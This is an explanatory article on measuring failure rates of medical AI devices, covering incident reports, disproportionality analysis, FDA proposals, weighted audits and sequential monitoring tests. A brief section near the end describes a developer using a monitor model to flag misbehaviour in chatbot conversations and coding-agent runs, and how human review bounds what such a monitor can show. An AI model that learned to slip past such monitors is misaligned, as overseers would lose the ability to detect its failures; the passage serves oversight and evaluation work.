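failure rate = reports / (uses × share of failures reported)

Suppose hospitals use a device 2 million times and file 10 reports, all describing genuine failures. The upper limits in the table are Clopper–Pearson limits for ten failures, calculated as 17.0 divided by the number of cases.

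| Share of failures reported | Estimated failure rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 118,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 11,800 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,180 |

Allowing for chance, the upper limit is 1.7 times the estimated failure rate, but the unknown share of failures that are reported changes both figures by a factor of up to 100. MAUDE gives neither that share nor the number of uses. A manufacturer often knows roughly how many times customers have used its device, but it can't easily know how many failures were never reported to it.

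The share of failures that get reported can fall to 1% without anyone behaving badly. If doctors notice half of the failures, connect 40% of those with the device, consider half of these reportable and report one in ten of the reportable ones, the share reported is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%.

An assessor who wants an upper limit on the failure rate needs a lower limit on the share of failures that are reported. If that share is at least 1%, then no reports in 2 million uses would limit the failure rate to 3/(2,000,000 × 0.01), or about 1 in 6,700, the same limit as a trial of 20,000 checked cases with no failures. But the minimum share has to hold for the type of failure being assessed. If doctors report 1% of all misses but none of those behind metal implants, an absence of reports does not limit the rate of implant misses, however many uses there are.

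The share of events that get reported also changes over time. If reports rise from 10 to 30 in a year with the same number of uses, the device may have become three times worse, or a news story may have made doctors three times as likely to report each event. Manufacturers of some devices can combine similar malfunctions into one summary report, so an analyst who counts reports may undercount events.

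### Comparing proportions instead of rates

Drug trials can also miss rare harms. According to Balendran and colleagues, studies during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants, about the size of the invented X-ray trial. After approval, drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and look for patterns.

A standard way of doing this, called disproportionality analysis, compares proportions among the reports. Let a be the number of reports of one kind of event for one product, and b the number of its other reports. Let c and d be the same counts for all other products. The proportional reporting ratio is:

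PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The counts that Babic and colleagues give for each product type can serve as an example. One of the types is MRI scanners:

| | Injuries | Other reports | Share that are injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scanners | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| All other product types | 68 | 856 | 7% |

The ratio is about 11. A common rule of thumb flags a combination for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the event, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which chance produces less than one time in twenty. The scanners easily meet all three criteria. However, the magnetic and radio-frequency fields of an MRI scanner can injure patients even when software plays no part, so this signal may be unrelated to AI.

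The comparison works without the number of uses or the share reported, under one assumption. Suppose device i has N_i uses and produces event j at a rate λ_ij. Suppose also that the share of these events reported is u_i · v_j, where u_i depends only on the device's users and v_j only on how noticeable the event is. The expected number of reports is then:

N_i · λ_ij · u_i · v_j

In a close relative of the PRR, the reporting odds ratio (a/b)/(c/d), everything except the rates cancels. With 1 for the device and event in question and 2 for the others, it comes to:

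(λ₁₁/λ₁₂) / (λ₂₁/λ₂₂)

The ratio therefore indicates how common one kind of event is relative to the device's other events. It can pick out a conspicuous failure that is much more common for one device than for similar ones, such as a monitoring system that keeps failing to send alerts, but it can't show that a device fails often. If the X-ray classifier missed ten times as many collapsed lungs as its competitors and also made ten times as many errors of every other kind, the ratio would be 1. It would also be 1 if all the classifiers on the market had the same weakness.

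Some signals will be false. Comparing 20 product types on the 27 broad categories of device problem that Ren and colleagues used would take 540 tests. Around a dozen could show an excess by chance even if the devices were all alike, and someone has to investigate each one. Doctors sometimes test a suspected side effect by stopping the drug and giving it again. The equivalent check can be easier for software, because engineers can run the same input through the same version if the report records both. Balendran and colleagues therefore want reports on AI systems to include the software version, how the data were processed and the events that led up to the error.

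### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether monitoring could make up for some uncertainty at the time of approval. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that generate text, images or other content. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices are hard to test fully in advance because they accept open-ended inputs, their outputs vary, and another company may change the model they run on.

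Few medical devices that use generative AI have reached the market. MedTech Dive reported that none on sale used it in a regulated way, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared a narrow language-model function in December 2025 for use under a clinician's supervision. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which helps to speed up development and review, to two programs with a more ambitious task, drafting chest X-ray reports for radiologists.

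The discussion paper grades the risk of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Before approval, the company would run benchmarks and then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, such as a silent trial or, for some devices, a prospective clinical study. The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after approval. The company might then repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, hospitals and others.

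Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and so has a commercial interest, strongly favours exchanging studies before approval for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before approval tests one version on one population months before launch, while monitoring continues after launch and catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Monitoring does draw its cases from the distribution the device meets in use, but patients bear the risk until it has produced enough evidence.

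Suppose the X-ray company could start selling its system after 300 cases without a serious miss, instead of 3,000. The upper limit on the rate of serious misses at launch would then be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The hospitals read about 8,200 X-rays a day, so up to 82 serious misses a day would be compatible with the trial. If doctors reported 1% of these, the FDA would receive less than one report a day. Incident reports therefore could not replace the 2,700 cases cut from the trial. The company would have to check outputs deliberately, and start with few enough patients that the checks could keep up.

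It is uncertain whether the FDA will accept the exchange. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after approval to settle some open questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to permit this. She adds that the agency may need new legal powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. The FDA describes its discussion paper as neither policy nor draft guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal guidance may be months or years away, noting that the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later.

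The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, with competing advice on how to regulate the devices, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports grading risk by independence and consequences, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

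An earlier FDA consultation, opened in September 2025, dealt more directly with performance in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after approval, medical groups said manufacturers should do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. But manufacturers depend on doctors and hospitals to tell them about most failures, so making manufacturers responsible does little to raise the share of failures reported.

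ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, plans to collect evidence directly from hospitals. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports of problems with AI, and has begun to receive them.

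More reports would help to find unsuspected kinds of failure, but the share of failures reported would still be unknown. The work with hospitals could produce failure rates if the hospitals count every use and find out what happened to patients even when nobody complained. Schabacker also doubted that having a clinician check each AI-read X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital audits how often the clinician catches serious errors. He urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a device, how they will detect its failures and who has the authority to switch it off.

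## Measuring failure rates during use

Incident reports give no failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. A hospital can estimate the rate by picking some of the system's cases itself and finding out what was wrong with each patient, whether or not anyone complained. It then updates this estimate and acts if the estimate crosses a threshold set in advance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* traces the idea to factories, where statistical limits define a normal range and anything outside it counts as a breach.

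### Random audits and the wait for a failure

The simplest audit picks cases at random. Suppose a hospital runs an X-ray classifier on 200 patients a day and verifies 5% of the cases, or ten a day, with CT scans or later follow-up. If the classifier makes a serious miss in 1 of every 10,000 cases, the audit will find one about every 1,000 days, by which time about 20 will have occurred. If the rate triples, the audit will find one about every 333 days. Finding a single miss in the first year is weak evidence that the rate has changed, because the audit has a 31% chance of finding at least one even at the old rate.

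Pooling the audits of 100 such hospitals makes the wait much shorter:

| | One hospital | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Verified cases a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for a miss at 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 days | 10 days |
| Average wait for a miss at 3 in 10,000 | 333 days | 3.3 days |
| Time to reach an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 if the audit finds no misses | 8 years | 30 days |

An analyst for the 100 hospitals could check the audit results once, after 30 days, and raise an alarm if the audit had found seven or more misses. At the old rate, the audit would find three misses on average and raise a false alarm only 3% of the time. At the tripled rate, it would find nine on average and raise the alarm 79% of the time. Even then, the alarm would come late for patients, because the hospitals would have had about 180 serious misses in those 30 days instead of 60.

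Pooling helps detect changes that affect every hospital, such as a faulty update. But if one hospital installs a new X-ray machine and its failure rate rises tenfold, the pooled rate rises by only 9%, too little to notice. The hospital's own audit would find a miss about every 100 days.

### Audits aimed at suspicious cases

The classifier is right about most randomly chosen images. An auditor can find more failures by checking images on which it had low confidence or disagreed with a second program. But such a sample contains a larger share of difficult images than the classifier normally sees, and *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that testing a system on such a sample makes it look worse than it is.

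The auditor can correct for this by recording the probability π_i that the audit would select case i. Each failure found then counts as 1/π_i failures, so one that had a 1 in 25 chance of selection counts as 25. Over N cases:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ (over failures found) 1/π_i

This is the same reweighting as in importance sampling, and it allows random and aimed checks to go into one unbiased estimate. In 100 days, the 100 hospitals read 2 million X-rays. Suppose they verify all of the 20,000 most suspicious ones and a random 4% of the rest, which makes 99,200 checks. They find 160 misses among the suspicious images and 2 among the others:

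(160 × 1 + 2 × 25) / 2,000,000 = 210 / 2,000,000, or about 1 in 9,500

Dividing the 162 misses by the 99,200 checks would give 1 in 612, nearly 16 times too high.

A random audit of the same size would find about ten misses, so the aimed audit gives engineers 16 times as many examples to study. But it lowers the upper limit on the overall miss rate only slightly, to about 1 in 6,300, compared with 1 in 5,800 for the random audit. Although the hospitals have counted every miss among the suspicious images, two misses in 79,200 ordinary images are compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 in 79,200.

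The estimate is unbiased only if every case has some chance of selection. If auditors never check images that the classifier labels with high confidence, its confident errors have a π of zero, and weighting cannot account for them. Aimed sampling also depends on a good measure of suspicion. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes it as brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) guards against this by moving partway back towards random selection.

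### Looking more than once

The analyst who checks once after 30 days has a 3% chance of a false alarm. In practice, people check every day or every week, and each check is another chance for random variation to cross the alarm threshold. If an analyst runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

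Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to test an ordinary confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. They recalculated it as the data grew to 1,000 observations, and the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. An analyst can divide the permitted 10% among all the recalculations, but this makes the limits needlessly wide because it ignores how much data successive recalculations share.

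A sequential test remains valid however often the hospitals check the results. One such test tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The stake starts at 1. Each verified miss multiplies it by 3, and each correct case multiplies it by 0.9998. These factors compare how likely each result is at a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 and at 1 in 10,000. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospitals can therefore raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

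With 1,000 verified cases a day, the stake falls by 18% on each day without a miss. If the failure rate has tripled since the start, the stake reaches 20 after about four weeks on average. For a single hospital, this takes about seven years. Larger changes are detected sooner, and *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay that is shorter for more harmful changes.

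The same idea can give a range of rates instead of an alarm. One gambler bets against each possible failure rate, and the range contains the rates whose gamblers have never reached 20. With 95% confidence, the true rate is in the range every time someone checks it. Statisticians call such a range a confidence sequence. It is wider than an ordinary confidence interval from the same data.

A gambler who has been losing for months is slow to detect a change. After 100 days at the normal failure rate, the stake has typically shrunk to about 1/8,000 of its starting value. If the rate then tripled, the gambler would need about 70 extra days just to make up the loss. Such long stable periods do occur. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US veterans' health service uses, and examined the start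 of the pandemic separately as a sudden change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every step and an alarm is raised when any test crosses its threshold. False alarms will then happen eventually, but if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, they are at least 1/δ steps apart on average. If a test starts every day and δ is 1 in 1,000, the average gap is at least 1,000 days. The stake now has to reach 1,000, so detecting a tripled rate takes about eight weeks.

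### Testing for worse performance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these tools to compare use with the trial. Let U be the upper limit on the failure rate under trial conditions, ε the largest increase that the hospital will tolerate, and L_t the lower end of a confidence sequence for the average failure rate in use up to time t. The alarm goes off when:

L_t > U + ε

If U is too low with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever too high with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds however the inputs change, but the method requires verified outcomes.

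In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. An alarm could go off only if the error rate rose by ten percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently set it off, although this change looks harmless to a person. In another experiment, the researchers added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently harmed performance.

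Those experiments looked for large increases in common errors. For rare failures, the trial limits what the test can detect. The invented trial's 3,000 clean cases give a U of 1 in 1,000, so a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 would stay far below the alarm level. The method also permits a fixed threshold, which the hospitals could set at 2 in 10,000. But L_t is based on the average failure rate since the start. If the rate triples after a normal year, that average would take another full year to pass 2 in 10,000, even if someone verifies every case.

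### Adding unverified cases

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to raise the alarm sooner by adding cases that nobody has verified. A second model guesses the correct answer for each. Its guesses are biased, so the method measures the bias on a few verified cases and removes it:

estimate = η · G_N + R_n − η · G_n

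G_N is the error rate computed from the guesses on the unverified cases, G_n is the rate computed from the guesses on the verified cases, and R_n is the true error rate on the verified cases. The setting η controls how heavily the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose η is 1, the error rate computed from the guesses is 8% on 1,000 unverified images and 7% on 100 verified ones, and the true rate on the verified ones is 5%. The estimate is then 8% + 5% − 7% = 6%.

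G_N and G_n have the same average, so they cancel in the long run and the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. The program may adjust η as it goes, provided it uses only earlier data. Good guesses reduce random variation, which narrows the confidence sequence.

Each step in the experiments supplied one verified case and 15 unverified ones. The first experiment tested an image classifier on increasingly noisy photographs, and the second tested a small language model on questions it could not answer.

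| | Noisy photographs | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate passes the permitted level | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with guesses added | about step 760 | about step 500 |
| Alarm with verified cases only | about step 800 | about step 530 |

The guesses therefore saved 30 to 40 verified cases, and better guesses saved more. With η adjusted automatically, the alarm on the questions came on average at step 509 with the weakest second model and at step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. By default, the researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a hospital that wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

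The saving almost disappears when failures are rare. Suppose the second model recognises every serious miss by the X-ray classifier but also reports an error in 1% of the cases the classifier got right. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 99% of the reported errors are false, and even the best η reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 1%. Using the guesses also widens the range of possible estimates, which the method has to allow for. As Zhang and colleagues show in their analysis of the delay, the method beats using verified cases alone only if the variance falls by enough to outweigh the effect of this wider range, and a 1% drop would not be enough.

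### Changed inputs without worse performance, and the reverse

Many hospitals monitor the inputs instead, because this doesn't require verified outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares two groups of patients by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, such as the share of patients below each age. Such a test can give a false alarm. Most of the distortions Podkopaev and Ramdas tried changed the images without consistently doing serious harm. The test can also miss a decline in performance, since the correct answers may change while the inputs stay the same.

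Even a drop in measured performance doesn't prove that the system has changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on credit models, cites research showing that a different mix of cases can by itself alter measures of how well a model ranks them, such as AUC. If a hospital starts seeing more borderline patients, the AUC could fall even though the system treats each kind of patient exactly as before.

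Another approach is to track the system's outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* did this for chest X-ray software with cumulative sum charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts add up small departures from the expected share of positive findings until the total crosses a limit. They can reveal that a program has begun to flag far too many or too few images, but a rare failure barely changes them. If the X-ray classifier flags 2% of images and starts to miss every collapsed lung behind an implant, the share falls to 1.99%. Even over a year's 3 million images, that difference is about the size of chance variation.

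A drift alarm is best treated as a reason to verify more cases. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that tests for a shift can signal a possible change in performance, but cannot measure how large the change is without verified outcomes.

### Estimating accuracy without verified outcomes

Some methods estimate performance from the system's own confidence. If a classifier is calibrated, its expected number of errors is the sum of the error probabilities it assigns to its predictions. For the calibrated classifier in the earlier example, that sum was 3,297 errors a year, which was exactly right.

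Now suppose several heart clinics join, and 3,000 of the high-confidence images show collapsed lungs behind implants, all of which the classifier misses with 99.99% confidence. The prediction is still 3,297, but the true number is about 6,300. The method assumes the classifier remains calibrated in use, and new confident errors break that assumption without changing any number the method uses.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) offers a more careful version. It measures how often a warning signal, such as low confidence, appears in use and subtracts the share of false warnings in the trial. The result is a lower limit on the failure rate. This limit is valid if any increase in the share of false warnings since the trial is no larger than the share of failures that the signal misses. Zhang and colleagues call such assumptions difficult to validate. Confident errors produce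 no warnings, so they do not raise the lower limit or set off the alarm, however many there are. The method raised no alarm in the test with noisy photographs.

### Late outcomes and altered ones

If medical outcomes take two weeks to verify, the 100 hospitals will read 280,000 X-rays after a faulty update before the first result arrives. At 3 misses per 10,000 X-rays, that is 84 patients with a missed diagnosis. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can handle outcomes that arrive late and in batches, but the first ones to arrive are not a random sample. A patient with a missed collapsed lung may return the next day, while it takes two uneventful weeks to confirm that a healthy patient was healthy. An analyst who counts each outcome as it arrives will therefore overestimate the failure rate, and should wait until every audited patient from a given week has an outcome.

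Doctors also act on predictions, which changes patients' outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the 60 cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have raised 80 false alarms when it raised 40. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the view that an effective model ought to affect the world, in which case a shift in the data can be a sign that it works. A hospital could withhold the predictions for a few randomly chosen patients to find out what happens without them, but that is hard to justify if doctors believe the warnings help.

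This is less of a problem for the X-ray classifier, because a lung is either collapsed or not when the technician takes the image. But auditors must not choose which patients to verify from the classifier's output alone. If only flagged patients get a CT scan, the audit will find false alarms and no misses. For software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images labeled normal.

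### Hospital programmes and a registry

Aravind Eye Hospitals in India uses software from Google and Verily to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Aravind's random audit of the software, which had by then screened more than 600,000 patients. About once a quarter, the audit programme drew some 400 images at random from all sites using the software, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. The paper covers 4,537 images from Aravind's patients between January 2019 and July 2023.

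These included 146 images with severe or proliferative disease, the two most dangerous grades. The software rated four of them as only moderate, but moderate cases are also referred to a specialist, so no patient with either grade went without a referral. The upper limit on the share missed is about 2%. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or Verily, estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 patients with these grades since 2019. At the upper limit, it would have failed to refer about 450 others. In a wider group of 398 images that also includes cases with signs of swelling at the centre of the retina, it missed 3.7%.

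The audit counted only images on which all three ophthalmologists agreed. This makes the reference answers more reliable, but it probably removes many of the hardest images, and the 2% limit does not apply to those.

The Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging programs that it developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe control charts of how often each program runs, tests for drift in patients and scanner settings, and yearly reviews. The weekly count for two programs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the program. An accuracy audit would not have found this, because there were no outputs to check. For three programs that outline organs or other structures, staff save their corrected outlines, which the team can compare with the originals.

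The American College of Radiology (ACR) now runs Assess-AI, a registry that pools data from many sites and covers a dozen uses of AI, including the detection of collapsed lungs. It reports how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's written report and compares each site with national figures. According to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, a language model extracts the findings from the reports, and sites can review the disagreements themselves. The registry can therefore detect a change at one hospital, or in one program across many hospitals, far sooner than an audit with CT scans could. But it can't detect findings that both the radiologist and the program miss, because it measures agreement rather than verified outcomes.

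### Monitoring a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots can examine far more cases. OpenAI uses about 200,000 real conversations per model to estimate how often its released models misbehave, and it has also used these rates to check its Deployment Simulation forecasts. It also runs a targeted search, using its models to find past conversations in which users grew more upset over time and to assess whether ChatGPT was to blame. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI separately monitored tens of millions of runs of its own staff's coding agents over five months and saw about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level.

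The monitor is another model, and its verdicts are not verified outcomes. People would therefore have to review the flagged runs and a random sample of the unflagged ones, with the same weights as in the hospital audit. If they read 3,000 unflagged runs and found no serious cases, the upper limit for unflagged runs would be 1 in 1,000, however many millions the monitor had checked. The amount of human checking sets the limit, as in a hospital, unless someone can establish the monitor's detection rate in another way. If the monitor recognised every serious case, a clean record over 10 million runs would give an upper limit of about 1 in 3.3 million.

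### What a correction does to the evidence

A single failure seldom reveals its cause. At the Mayo Clinic, a program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed. Staff then had to draw the outlines by hand, which raised the typical turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. Cook and colleagues note that resolving such problems often requires accumulating examples.

Suppose the audit finds that the X-ray classifier missed a collapsed lung behind an implant. The company checks more images with implants, finds that the classifier misses most collapsed lungs in them, and tells hospitals to send all such images to a radiologist. This protects patients while the engineers retrain the classifier. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a system can make it worse, so the old version's record counts as evidence about the new one only to the extent that the company can justify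 its confidence that the new version is no worse.

The verified images keep more of their value than the record does. Whether a lung had collapsed doesn't depend on the software, so the company can run the 99,200 audited images through the new version without waiting for new outcomes. It must leave out any images it used to find or repair the fault and replace them with new images of patients with implants. It also needs the original selection probabilities to weight the results, or the new estimate will be as distorted as the unweighted 1 in 612. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* recommends recording how each case was selected, because later models will reuse the same archive.

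A chatbot's developer can reuse much less, because the new model writes new replies to the old messages and someone has to judge each of those replies.
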